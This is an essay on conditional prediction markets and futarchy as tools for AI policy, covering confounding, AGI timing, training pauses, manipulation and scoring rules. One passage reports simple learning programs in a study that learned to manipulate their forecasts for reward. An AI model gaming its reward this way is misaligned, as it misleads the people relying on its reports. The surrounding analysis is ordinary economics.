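Suppose there is a 30% chance that advanced AI is highly dangerous. Legislators pass a licensing law with probability 80% if the danger is high and 20% if it is low. Without the law, the chance of a catastrophe is 20% under high danger and 2% under low danger. The law halves both, to 10% and 1%. In 10,000 possible futures, that gives:

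| | Futures with the law | Catastrophes with the law | Futures without the law | Catastrophes without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High danger | 2,400 | 240 | 600 | 120 |
| Low danger | 1,400 | 14 | 5,600 | 112 |
| Total | 3,800 | 254 | 6,200 | 232 |

Accurate markets would put the risk at 254 / 3,800 = 6.7% given the law and 232 / 6,200 = 3.7% given no law, so the law seems to add three percentage points of risk.

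The law's actual effect is the difference between imposing it in all 10,000 futures and blocking it in all of them. Imposing it would lead to 3,000 × 10% + 7,000 × 1% = 370 catastrophes, a risk of 3.7%. Blocking it would lead to 3,000 × 20% + 7,000 × 2% = 740 catastrophes, a risk of 7.4%. So the law halves the risk, even though the prices make it look harmful.

The prices are misleading because danger is high in 63% of the futures with the law and in only 10% of those without it. If the law had no effect, the price of a catastrophe given the law would be 13.4%. The law halves that to 6.7%, which is still above the 3.7% price without the law. It would have to remove more than 72% of the risk for a catastrophe to be priced lower with the law than without it.

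The bias arises when decision-makers respond to something that traders don't know yet. A commenter on the North Korean example pointed out that the bias disappears if everyone learns Kim's fate before the election. If he is still in power, the chance of an attack is 50% whoever wins. Similarly, if everyone knew that AI was highly dangerous, the prices would be 10% with the law and 20% without it, and the comparison would be correct. But legislators might have seen secret test results, or the vote might be two years away, with time for an alarming accident in between. Contracts traded long before the decision are therefore especially vulnerable to the bias.

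In June 2026, seven people had traded in Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?*, which stood at 35%. It covers binding federal rules for models whose hacking or biosecurity capabilities are at least similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. If someone added a contract on whether a major AI-assisted cyberattack would happen in 2027 if the US enacted such rules, a high price could simply mean that traders expect the government to act only after these models have done serious damage.

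Confounding can also make a decision look safer than it is. Dynomight gives the example of a blogger who lets people bet on whether he will reinstate a banned commenter if he reads the person's appeal. An assistant forwards only appeals with at least an 80% chance of success. Dynomight argues that even a terrible appeal would then trade at 80% or more, because the bet counts only if the assistant thought the appeal was good. A reader replied that this is overstated, since traders who know more than the assistant could still profit by selling bets on hopeless appeals below that price. But on average, prices would still be higher than the chance of reinstatement if the blogger read every appeal.

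AI companies also screen their models. As an example of a conditional forecast, Abaluck gave the chance of a biological disaster if OpenAI releases a future model. If OpenAI released only models that did well in its safety tests, a low price would partly reflect those tests. It wouldn't show that releasing a model that had failed them would be safe.

### AGI by 2030 or after 2040

"Doom if AGI by 2040?" stood at 45% on Manifold in April 2026. If a matching contract for AGI after 2040 stood at 30%, the gap of 15 percentage points would not by itself show how much waiting reduces the risk, because the date when AGI arrives is also evidence about the technology.

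For example, there might be a 40% chance that today's methods are enough to build AGI and that the resulting systems are hard to control, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Otherwise, AGI needs new ideas that also make it easier to control, and the risk is 5%. In the simplest case, these risks are the same whenever AGI arrives, so delaying it has no benefit.

| | Chance | AGI by 2030 | AGI after 2040 | Risk of catastrophe |
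|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods are enough | 40% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| AGI needs new ideas | 60% | 10% | 60% | 5% |

AGI arrives by 2030 with today's methods in 28% of futures and with new ideas in 6%. The price of a catastrophe given AGI by 2030 is therefore (28 × 20% + 6 × 5%) / 34, or about 17%. AGI arrives after 2040 with today's methods in 4% of futures and with new ideas in 36%, so the price given AGI after 2040 is (4 × 20% + 36 × 5%) / 40, or 6.5%. The prices differ by about 11 percentage points even though delaying AGI would not change the risk.

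The gap is also misleading if delay helps. Suppose waiting until after 2040 would halve the risk for both kinds of AGI, because researchers would have more time to work on safety. The later price would then be about 3%. But a government that learned that AGI was about to arrive in 2029 would probably be dealing with the hard-to-control kind. Waiting would reduce its risk from 17% to about 9%, not to 3%.

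It also matters why AGI arrives late. If it is late because governments agreed on a moratorium, they would probably be better at managing AGI too. A war or an economic collapse could also delay it, and might leave governments less able to cope. The gap could even understate the value of delay. If today's methods produced systems that were easier to control than later ones, the early price would look reassuring.

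### Separating dates and adding conditions

The preferred solution in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* is to let the market determine the decision, which creates other problems. The remedies below are for markets that don't determine the decision.

The simplest precaution is to have the condition come before the outcome. Dynomight describes bets on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the board firing the chief executive within a month. A fall in the share price next year then can't have caused the firing. A contract on a licensing law could similarly require the law to pass by the end of 2027 and count only catastrophes from 2028 onwards. This would exclude laws that legislators pass in response to a catastrophe, but not laws they pass because they expect one.

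If traders can identify the confounder, an exchange can add it to the contracts as a further condition. In the licensing example, there would be separate prices for a catastrophe given each combination of law and danger, plus an ordinary market that puts the chance of high danger at 30%. Weighting the prices by that chance recovers the law's effect:

risk if somebody imposes the law = 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%

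risk if somebody blocks the law = 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

Nobody can look up whether "danger is high", so the exchange would need a substitute, such as whether a serious AI accident happens before the vote. Suppose an accident has a 70% chance under high danger and a 10% chance under low danger. Suppose also that legislators respond to other evidence of danger too, so that the law's chances depend on the danger itself. Using accidents as the added condition would then give a risk of 5.7% with the law and 4.6% without it. These figures are closer to the truth than the original prices, but they still make the law look harmful.

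Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of contracts. Five confounders would require 64 conditional contracts, and the exchange would have to void all but one of them. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* adds that traders may disagree about what the confounders are, and that expert opinion may change while the market is open. One commenter replied that far fewer contracts may be enough if people know which factors affect which, and each factor has only a few causes. It is doubtful that AI policy meets these conditions.

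Dynomight dislikes this remedy because it requires controlling for everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, but nothing that the decision affects. For instance, if a licensing law works by preventing small accidents that could grow into large ones, comparing only futures with the same number of accidents after the law passes would hide much of its benefit.

### Prices before and after the news

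In 2004, US share prices tended to rise and fall with George W. Bush's chances of re-election. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) reports that several commentators concluded that his re-election would raise the S&P 500 by about 20%. More likely, bad economic news hurt both Bush's chances and share prices. When a disappointing jobs report came out three weeks before the election, the prediction market contract on his re-election fell by 1.5 percentage points and S&P futures fell by about 0.5%.

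Election night was a better test, because most of the news was about who would win. Leaked exit polls reduced Bush's chances from 55% to 30%, and shares fell by 1%. Dividing the 1% fall by the 25-point drop in his chances suggests that his re-election was worth 4% to the stock market. When the real results contradicted the polls, his chances rose from 30% to over 90% and shares gained about 1.5%, which suggests 2.5%. Both estimates are far below 20%.

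The same method could work for a licensing law. If everyone already knows that danger is high, the law has an 80% chance of passing. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% with the law and 20% without it, so the price of a catastrophe is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. When the law passes, the price falls only 2 points, to 10%, because traders mostly expected the law. Dividing the 2 points by 0.2, the rise in the law's probability, gives 10 points, the law's true effect under high danger.

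The method fails if the vote reveals the danger. With the original numbers, the price of the catastrophe contract would rise from 4.9% before the vote to 6.7% when the law passed. The decision therefore has to surprise traders without giving them any other information about AI. A governor's veto for purely political reasons might qualify.

The market must also be active enough for the price to respond before other news arrives. On election day in 2004, prices on the betting exchange Tradesports took until about 5:30 p.m. to reflect exit polls that stock traders had mostly responded to by 3:30. A Manifold contract with only a few traders might take weeks to respond.

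Any news that changes a law's chances can be informative, so legislators don't necessarily have to wait for the final vote. Hanania uses this reasoning to conclude that Javier Milei's policies are good for Argentina, based on how markets react to changes in Milei's political fortunes. But stock and bond prices measure what is good for investors. An AI law could reduce the risk of catastrophe and still lower the value of AI companies.

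### Lucky breaks and narrow votes

Confounding disappears if the decision is random. Dynomight recommends deliberate randomisation where it is practical, though not for no-fly zones. Even without it, luck sometimes influences a decision enough to reduce confounding.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz propose using markets to price the effects of a lucky event before it happens. To find out how John Edwards would have done as the Democratic nominee in 2004, they imagine a sex scandal involving his only rival. The scandal would raise Edwards's chance of winning the nomination without making him a better candidate. One contract pays $1 if Edwards wins the nomination, another pays $1 if there is a scandal, and a third pays $1 if both happen. Two more pay the Democratic vote share if Edwards is the nominee, one of them only if there is also a scandal. Together, the five prices show how well Edwards would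 do in the futures where he owed his nomination to the scandal.

For the licensing law, the event could be a scandal in its sponsor's private life. Suppose the scandal would lower the law's chance of passing from 80% to 60% under high danger and from 20% to zero under low danger. Its overall chance would fall from 38% to 18%. The market price of a catastrophe would be 4.9% without the scandal and 5.6% with it. Dividing this increase of 0.74 points by 0.2, the drop in the law's chance of passing, gives 3.7 points, which is exactly how much the law reduces the risk.

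The event doesn't have to happen for this method to work, but the prices must be extremely accurate. If the 5.6% price were off by half a point, the estimate would be 1.2 or 6.2 points instead of 3.7. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge this sensitivity and note that it would also make manipulation more rewarding. The event must also affect the outcome only through the decision. A scandal about the sponsor hiding evidence of AI risks would not work as the event, because it would also change what people believed about the risks.

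Robin Hanson's remedy, in *Conditional Close Election Markets*, is to use contracts that count only if a particular party wins and the election is close. Ordinary conditional prices cover all the circumstances in which each party could win, and these may be very different for Republicans and Democrats. For example, voters might prefer Republicans when war looks likely. But if a coin toss decided an exact tie, the circumstances would be the same whichever party won, so any difference in the prices would reflect the winner's effect. Contracts on very close elections approximate this, as long as the winner's effect doesn't change abruptly around a tie.

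Hanson found that six of 57 US presidential elections were won by less than 1% of the vote. A contract that requires both a margin that small and a win by a particular party would therefore have roughly a 5% chance of counting. Hanson considers such a market feasible with enough subsidies. But with the five-year wait, 4% bond and 10% true risk from the earlier example, nobody would have a financial reason to correct any price between 2 and 83 cents.

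A close result can also have effects of its own. Dynomight imagines a candidate who attacks the legitimacy of elections. If his opponent wins narrowly, riots might follow and foreign enemies might take advantage, so she would look more dangerous than she would be after a clear victory. In a legislature, a law that passes by one vote may owe more to planning than to luck, because party leaders often count their supporters in advance and delay a bill until they have a majority. Such a law may also be weaker than one with broad support, so its effects might not be a good guide to those of a stronger law.

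### Planning for a future somebody else chooses

One commenter on *Prediction Markets are Confounded* defended futarchy as a way to combine what people know about how events correlate, "nothing more and nothing less". Someone who can't influence the decision may need exactly that information.

A hospital deciding how much to spend on preparing for an AI-related disaster should plan for a 6.7% risk if the licensing law passes. The 3.7% risk from imposing the law in every future would be too low, because legislators usually pass the law when danger is high. In the timing example, a safety team planning for AGI by 2030 should likewise assume a 17% risk, even if the early date causes none of it.

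In *Predict P(A|B) & P(A|B’) With New Conditional Pairs*, Metaculus asks whether the US will restrict computing capacity before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040. A chipmaker choosing where to build factories would want to know the answer whether or not the machines caused the restrictions. But to know whether lobbying could prevent the restrictions, it would need a causal estimate.

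## Does letting the market choose the policy remove the bias?

In the licensing example, the law looked dangerous because legislators knew more about AI's dangers than traders did and usually passed the law when the danger was high. Suppose they had promised to follow the market instead. If nobody learned anything new before the decision, high danger would be equally likely with or without the law. Accurate prices would then show that the law halves the risk of catastrophe, so the legislators would pass it.

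Robin Hanson's futarchy lets the market choose the policy. His critics doubt that this removes the bias, because people keep learning things while a market is open.

### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Hanson (2000), in *Futarchy*, proposed that voters choose the government's goals and speculators work out how to reach them. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. When a betting market clearly estimated that a proposed policy would raise this measure, the policy would become law.

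Hanson thinks governments often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, even though some people understood the harm in advance. He doesn't want to put those experts in charge, because they might serve themselves and would soon stop being the people who know most. A market pays anyone who corrects a wrong price, and people who overrate their knowledge lose money until they stop betting. Hanson points out that markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales, and that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts.

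The welfare measure could start from GDP and add happiness, inequality, health, leisure and the environment. Suppose representatives combine these into an index, and two contracts each pay one cent per index point in ten years. One contract is void unless the government adopts a policy, and the other is void if it does. If the first trades at $1.04 and the second at $1.01, the government adopts the policy and the exchange refunds everyone who traded the second.

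Voters may not agree on a single measure. Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that anyone who wants to make consistent decisions has to reduce all their values to one scale anyway. But futarchy needs a more precise scale than a legislature does, because bets have to be settled on it.

### A market on pausing large training runs

Suppose a government uses a market to decide whether to pause AI training runs above a certain size for two years. Traders expect that if people survive, the index in 2040 will be 150 without the pause and 145 with it, because the pause delays useful products. They put the risk of extinction by then at 2% without the pause and 1% with it. If extinction counts as zero, the expected score is 147 without the pause and about 144 with it, so futarchy rejects the pause.

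Representatives could give extinction a negative score, and the pause would win if that score were below −345. The decision would then depend on the score representatives set, which traders can't help them choose.

Even a very large penalty might not affect the prices, because traders can't collect after extinction. If the bets settled only in 2040, traders would compare 150 with 145 and the market would reject the pause. The index would therefore have to include harms that leave people alive to collect, such as deaths in AI accidents or thefts of dangerous models. It could also include a panel's estimate of the remaining extinction risk, but then traders would be predicting the opinions of experts, whom Hanson didn't want to put in charge.

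The payout date is also hard to choose. A payout in 2030 would reflect most of the pause's drawbacks and few of its benefits. A payout in 2045 would reflect more of both, but traders would have to wait almost 20 years. Hanson notes that every form of government has to deal with great uncertainty, but legislators can guess about 2045 without anyone having to lock up money until then.

The government would also have to define the alternative. If it rejected the pause and passed a milder law a month later, the price without the pause would include the effects of the milder law.

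Hanson's preferred demonstration avoids most of these problems. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes of a conversation with him, he would like to open markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. Anyone can see whether an executive has left, and the consequences appear fairly soon. Hanson guessed that starting the markets would cost about $1 million.

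### News between the price and the decision

Hanson calls the bias "decision selection bias" and says he discussed it in a talk in October 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he gives an example in which the prices favour keeping a chief executive, although someone who knew only what the traders know should fire him. He designed the example as a worst case. He also varies how the share price with the executive relates to the price without him, and argues that such reversals are rare. He would prevent them by letting the market decide directly, or by letting the board trade so that its knowledge enters the price. He says the company should also announce when it is about to decide and measure prices over a short, known period. It could pay more for information just before that period, so that traders don't hold their news back.

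A government considering a pause could publish its secret test results before the market closed, or let officials trade on them. But publishing some results might help attackers, and many voters would dislike officials betting on their own decisions. Letting the market price decide avoids both problems, but the government would have to ignore an alarming result that arrived after the market closed.

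### The coin experiment

The blogger Dynomight warned in 2022 that conditional markets supply only conditional probabilities. In 2025, Dynomight argued that letting the market choose the policy doesn't solve this, because the final price reflects what other traders have learned, and anyone who bets earlier has to allow for that.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 20% of the time or one that does so 60% of the time. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents. Now suppose the seller scans the coin after the sale and refunds the buyer unless heads is at least 50% likely. The contract then counts only if the coin is the 60% one, so it is worth 60 cents. Dynomight argues that a decision market works like a less reliable scanner. If the seller flips the coin only when the market price is high, and some traders know more than others, the 60% coin is more likely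 to be flipped than the 20% coin.

This can put a worse option ahead of a better one. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who wants heads and has to choose now.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, tested the example with play money, using one market for each coin. Under the rules, the truth about coin B would be revealed 24 hours before the markets closed. The coin with the higher closing price would then be flipped, and everyone who had bet on the other would get a refund. Coin B rose to 90%, far above coin A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. Another user opened more markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

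The traders were acting sensibly, since buying coin B at 90 cents carried little risk:

| Coin B | Chance | Coin with the higher closing price | Result for a buyer of B at 90 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 59% | B | Gains 10 cents |
| Always tails | 41% | A | Gets 90 cents back |

If the market always chose correctly after the announcement, B would be worth buying at any price below $1. A price of 90 cents makes sense if traders expect the market to choose the wrong coin about 14% of the time.

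Dynomight saw the result as confirmation. One could reply that although the early prices were wrong, the closing prices could still lead to the right choice, because everyone would know about coin B by then. Dynomight therefore proposed another version in which somebody draws a random number from 1 to 30 every day. A 1 closes the markets, a 2 reveals the truth about coin B, and any other number changes nothing.

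The decision is now equally likely to come before or after the announcement. A buyer of B wins whenever B is the always-heads coin (a 59% chance). She loses only if B is the always-tails coin and the markets close before anyone finds out (a 20.5% chance). Otherwise, she gets a refund. The fair price is therefore 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.205), or about 74 cents. If the draw closes the markets before the announcement, the markets select B over A, which is the wrong choice.

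That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger. By the same calculation, the market would choose B over A if B's chance of being the always-heads coin were above about 43%. It could then choose a coin with about a 43% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions and that basing decisions on them would be a mistake. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then somebody decides. But he thinks practical versions of futarchy can avoid that order. When nobody knows the date of the decision in advance, he would run a new market just before each possible date with three options: coin A, coin B, or waiting. If the announcement were sure to come, waiting would give an 84% chance of heads, since the market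 could choose B if it always landed heads and A if it didn't. A market offering this option should therefore wait.

*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the site's newsletter, compares the experiment to gerrymandering, a real problem for republics but not usually a reason to abandon them. It calls the experiment artificial because the odds were known exactly, the information was sure to arrive before the end, and the market alone determined the decision. But Hanson recommends letting the market alone determine the decision. The odds also don't have to be known exactly for the bias to arise, since traders only need to expect that they will learn more about one option than the other.

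A reader of Dynomight's post made a stronger defence. Suppose a market chooses among cancer treatments, and one option is to cut off the patient's left leg, which would be best only if a scan gave a very unusual result. Before the scan, traders can safely buy that contract at a high price, because they will almost certainly get a refund. But if the price rose almost high enough for the option to win without the scan, they would worry that the treatment would happen, and would sell. The prices of unlikely options might then be wrong even though the market chose the best treatment.

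This defence depends on traders knowing when the decision will come. In Dynomight's second version, the markets have only a 1 in 30 chance of closing on any given day, so traders can leave coin B at 74 cents. The timing of AI policy decisions is often uncertain too. An accident could force a vote on a pause at any time, and a safety researcher might publish a decisive result before the vote. Hanson's waiting option would help if the government were able to wait, but an accident might force it to decide immediately.

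Dynomight also claims to have proved that no change to the payouts can solve the problem.

### Extravagance in good times

Another critic argues that futarchy would let traders gamble on the state of the economy at the public's expense. For example, building a giant bronze bull in Times Square for half a billion dollars would waste money, but if traders believe that a market would approve the bull only in good times, they will treat its approval as a sign of prosperity.

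Suppose the welfare index will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, and the two are equally likely. The bull lowers the index by 5 points either way. The market approves it 70% of the time when good times are coming and 30% of the time when they aren't. After approval, there is a 70% chance of good times, so the expected index is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 − 5 = 80. After rejection, the chance is 30% and the expected index is 65. The bull therefore gets the higher forecast, although building it lowers the average index from 75 to 70. According to the critic, a trader who priced only the bull's real effect would lose money.

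A market could also reject a useful AI pause. If traders took its approval as a sign that AI was highly dangerous, the pause would look harmful for the same reason as the licensing law.

These examples assume that approval is correlated with good times or with danger, but it is less clear why that would be true if the market really makes the decision. Just before the close, everyone can see which option is ahead, so traders learn nothing more about the economy from its approval unless new information arrives at the last moment. This is why Hanson wants a short, announced period for measuring prices.

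The losing option is harder to price correctly. If traders believed that only terrible economic news could make the market reject the bull, the contract for rejection would stay cheap. The exchange would refund it when the bull won, so nobody would lose money on the mistaken belief. A rich trader could buy enough of the rejection contract to put it ahead, and the bet would then not be refunded. Smaller traders would need others to join them.

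Ford provides a little evidence. In the mid-2000s it ran conditional markets on how much consumers would like new car features if the company tested them in market research. Features that traded at low and intermediate prices turned out to be overpriced. The critic attributes this to traders thinking that managers would only test a feature if they had seen some merit in it. Employees may also have been too optimistic about Ford's ideas. Either way, managers chose which features to test, so the markets are weak evidence of what happens when the price determines the decision.

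### Futarchy in crypto organisations

Ethereum (2014), the organisation behind the cryptocurrency network, introduced futarchy to people designing organisations that run on software. These organisations often issue a token that trades like a share, and its price gives them an unusually simple measure of welfare. In the version of futarchy that MetaDAO and others use, a proposal passes if traders expect the token to be worth more with it than without it.

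Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, used a different measure for a grants contest. It opened conditional markets on 23 candidates and funded the five that traders expected to attract the most deposits to its group of networks. The measure was clear and the organisation could check it within months. But even if all five did well, that wouldn't show the market had chosen the best candidates, because the other 18 might have done better with the same money.

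Manifold users also tested futarchy by playing a best-of-seven game of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, who secretly chose his move before each round's markets opened. For each possible move, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move, and Manifold played the one with the highest price. Tumbles could bet too, until 12 hours before the round ended. Manifold won 4–3. The newsletter joked about the win but didn't treat it as a meaningful test. If both sides had chosen at random, each would have had an even chance of winning.

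### Proposals designed to beat the market

In a crypto organisation, the person who writes a proposal often gains from it and can also trade on it. The pseudonymous writer distbit describes several ways to exploit this in *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026). In distbit's invented examples, a proposal passes if the organisation's token is worth at least 2% more with it than without it.

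In one, a consultant asks for $1 million for work the organisation doesn't need. Traders think the token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. The consultant offers to buy tokens at $1.02 on condition that the proposal passes, overpaying by 4 cents each. If traders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 but still makes $600,000 overall. They would have to sell him 25 million to make the scheme unprofitable. If the proposal fails, he gets his money back and loses only the cost of submitting it.

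Traders might not sell enough to stop him. Current holders of the token may think the payment is slightly harmful but still prefer to keep their tokens. Outsiders could sell if the exchange let them bet against the token, but they would risk losing money if the proposal was better than it looked. In another example, somebody asks for $750,000 for a package with confidential terms. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the package is bad, in which case selling a million tokens would earn her $26,000. If the package is good, she would lose $60,000. On average, she would lose $8,400, so she doesn't trade, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad.

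A proposer can also make rejection worse. For example, a company that supplies the organisation's trading funds asks for a $500,000 grant worth only $100,000 to the organisation, and threatens to withdraw its services if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the token's value after rejection to $0.965, so the proposal passes at $0.99. The price is accurate, but the organisation would do better with a reputation for never giving in to threats. An AI company could use the same tactic against a licensing law by threatening to move its research abroad if the law passed.

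One reader replied that traders would punish such proposals more heavily than distbit assumed. As an example, he described someone who had asked Kleros, another crypto organisation, to hire him at an inflated salary. The reader estimated that the proposal would cost Kleros perhaps 1% or 2% of its value, but he would have valued its token 5% to 10% lower if it passed, because approval would suggest that Kleros was vulnerable to similar demands. distbit answered that this larger discount comes partly from the same selection bias that distorts other decisions, since approval is a sign that the organisation was already vulnerable, whether or not it makes the problem worse. Holders might also prefer to keep their tokens at the lower value.

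Refunds make manipulation cheaper because a manipulator loses little if the attempt fails. Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, suggests replacing refunds with four kinds of shares, one for each combination of decision and outcome, and calculating the conditional probabilities from their prices. Trades would then stand whatever the decision. This would also help honest traders. If somebody buys 100 refundable shares at €0.50 and sells them at €0.75, the exchange can't let her withdraw the €25 profit until the decision is made, because it may have to cancel both trades. With the four kinds of shares, she could sell her remaining position and withdraw her money.

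distbit's own solution is to have trusted reviewers reject vague proposals, threats and contracts that don't oblige the proposer to deliver. These reviewers could also block good proposals or let their own bad ones through. That is a serious drawback for an organisation that wants to run without anyone in charge, but less so for a government, whose legislators already control which bills come to a vote.

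The incentive to manipulate the market would be much larger if it chose government policy. If a pause on training would cost an AI company $10 billion, and the company had to overpay by 3 cents per contract to keep the price of "no pause" ahead, other traders would have to sell it more than 330 billion contracts before the manipulation cost more than the pause. Those traders' bets would also depend on an index and might not pay out for years, whereas crypto traders can bet on a token with a daily market price.

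## Can payment rules make honest forecasts the best strategy?

A company that would lose billions from an AI pause has a reason to manipulate a market used to decide whether to impose one. But a trader who doesn't care which policy is adopted can also profit from a false forecast. She earns money by correcting wrong prices, and only bets on the adopted policy count. She can therefore gain by steering the government toward the policy whose price she can improve most, which may not be the better policy.

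Economists and computer scientists have found payment rules that remove this temptation, but they require the government to choose the policy partly by lot.

### A profitable lie

Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two AI policies has the higher forecast chance of success. A trader knows that policy A would succeed with probability 80% and policy B with probability 60%. The current prices are 70% for A and 30% for B, and she is the last to trade. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an honest report leads the government to adopt A, and her expected gain is

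0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.026

She does better by reporting 60% for B and 59% for A. The government then adopts B, and her expected gain is

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

The false report on A costs her nothing because the market voids every bet on A. If each point is worth $100, she expects to make about $19 by lying and $2.60 by reporting honestly. The government ends up with a policy that has a 60% chance of success instead of one with an 80% chance.

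An expert can earn nothing by forecasting honestly. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1/3 chance. If he reports this, the company invests in wind, and he earns nothing because his forecast for wind matches the market's. If he pretends that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and he can expect to earn money for having forecast that solar would probably fail.

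Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule can guarantee honesty if the decision-maker always picks the option with the best forecast. Chen and Kash's group extended the result to any method of choosing that can rule an option out completely. Suppose two traders agree about policy A but disagree about policy B, and the final prices make the government certain to adopt A. Nobody will see how B would have turned out, so any given report has the same expected payment for both traders. No payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer reporting her true forecast.

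Such markets can still lead to good choices. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, trained simple learning programs to forecast which of two urns was the kind the decision-maker wanted, using coloured balls drawn from the urns as evidence. When the decision-maker always picked the urn with the best forecast, the programs learned to manipulate the forecasts, yet the resulting choices were often surprisingly good. But an AI policy is much harder to judge than an urn, and the programs had many rounds to adapt to one another.

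### Giving every option a chance

The remedy first appeared in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* by Chen, Kash and colleagues. Under it, every option keeps some chance of being adopted whatever the prices are, and the market divides each trader's score by the chance the adopted option had of being chosen.

Suppose the government gives the policy with the better forecast a 99% chance and the other a 1% chance. If the trader is honest about both, her expected gain is

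0.99 × (0.026 / 0.99) + 0.01 × (0.192 / 0.01) = 0.026 + 0.192 = 0.218

The chances cancel out, so the answer would be the same if B had a 40% chance. She has no reason to influence the choice, because she expects to earn the full reward for both corrections either way. Lying about A now costs her money. If she reports 59%, her expected score on A falls from 0.026 to −0.074, and her total falls to 0.118.

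If the scores weren't divided, the lottery wouldn't make honesty her best strategy. With the same 99% and 1% chances, she would expect 0.027 from honesty and 0.189 from lying.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be graded, unless the assistant gives it extra weight. If every question has some chance of being graded and the weights correctly offset those chances, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

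A decision market is "strictly proper" if a trader can maximize her expected payment only by reporting her true beliefs, whatever the final prices are. The general theorem is that such a payment rule exists if and only if every option has a chance above zero of being chosen at every possible set of final prices. The decision-maker can set the exact chances after seeing the prices, as long as traders trust that none of them will be zero.

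The theorem assumes that traders care only about their average winnings, have no stake in which policy is chosen and cannot influence whether it succeeds. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a market where traders can influence the outcome, and finds that they may collude on a price that reveals little of what they know. The theorem also considers each report separately, so somebody who plans to trade twice might still profit by misleading the others first and correcting them later.

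Honest reports also don't guarantee that the final price combines everything traders know. Chen and colleagues could extend the existing proofs for ordinary prediction markets only to cases where a trader's information about one option reveals nothing about the others. This is rarely true in AI policy. For example, evidence that AI is highly dangerous should change the forecasts both with and without a licensing law.

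On the other hand, the division by chances also corrects for confounding, provided the decision really is a lottery. In the earlier licensing example, legislators passed the law with probability 80% if the danger was high and 20% if it was low, which made a helpful law look harmful. Suppose they had announced those chances and drawn lots. Bets on the law would then count 1.25 times under high danger and five times under low danger. The price of a catastrophe given the law would be

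(240 × 1.25 + 14 × 5) / (2,400 × 1.25 + 1,400 × 5) = 370 / 10,000 = 3.7%

This is the true risk if the law is imposed in every future. The same calculation without the law gives 7.4%, which is also correct. But real legislators don't vote by drawing lots, so the 80% describes an outsider's uncertainty about how they will vote, and nobody could look it up afterwards to adjust the payments.

### Payments a hundred times larger

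If the worse-looking option has a 1% chance of being chosen, the market has to multiply every payment in that branch by 100. The table shows what the honest trader would gain or lose at $100 a point. The last column is for a version of the market with tradable shares.

| What happens | Chance | Gain with scores | Gain with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government adopts A, which succeeds | 79.2% | +$13 | −$42 |
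| Government adopts A, which fails | 19.8% | −$41 | −$97 |
| Government adopts B, which succeeds | 0.6% | +$6,931 | +$12,431 |
| Government adopts B, which fails | 0.4% | −$5,596 | −$97 |

Her expected gain is about $22 in both versions. With scores, however, the exchange would need her to deposit $5,596 to be sure she could pay, and few people would lock up that much for years to earn about $22.

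The sponsor's possible losses grow too. At $100 a point, the maximum loss rises from $69, as in the earlier yes-or-no market, to about $6,900 in a branch with a 1% chance. The maximum grows without limit as the chance approaches zero, so a sponsor with a fixed budget can't make the lottery as small as it likes. At $10,000 a point, a government willing to lose up to $1 million would have to give each option at least a 0.7% chance.

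Wang and Pfeiffer designed the version with shares, which look more like the contracts familiar to traders. A share in B's success pays $1 divided by B's chance of adoption, here $100, if the government adopts B and it succeeds. Otherwise it pays nothing, with no refund if the government adopts A. The trader can lose at most the roughly $97 she paid for her shares. But she loses money 99.4% of the time and needs a rare, large payout to come out ahead, so the assumption that traders care only about average winnings is hard to believe here.

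The shares also move risk to the sponsor, who can't know the maximum loss in advance because traders may buy any number of shares. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest using outside insurers. In the example, an insurer could collect the $56 that the trader spent on B and owe $5,596 if the government adopts B. This would bring the sponsor's largest payment on B back to about $6,900. Such insurance should be fairly cheap because a random draw doesn't depend on the state of the economy, but the insurer would want some profit.

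### Drawing lots for a law or treaty

The lottery sometimes requires the government to adopt a policy that everyone thinks is worse. If a licensing law would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 7.4% to 3.7%, a 1% chance of rejecting it adds 0.037 percentage points of risk on average. The lottery would be worth this added risk if honest forecasts made legislators more than about one percentage point likelier to identify the better option. But if the catastrophe were human extinction, the added risk would amount to about three million expected deaths, which is a lot of harm to accept for accurate forecasts.

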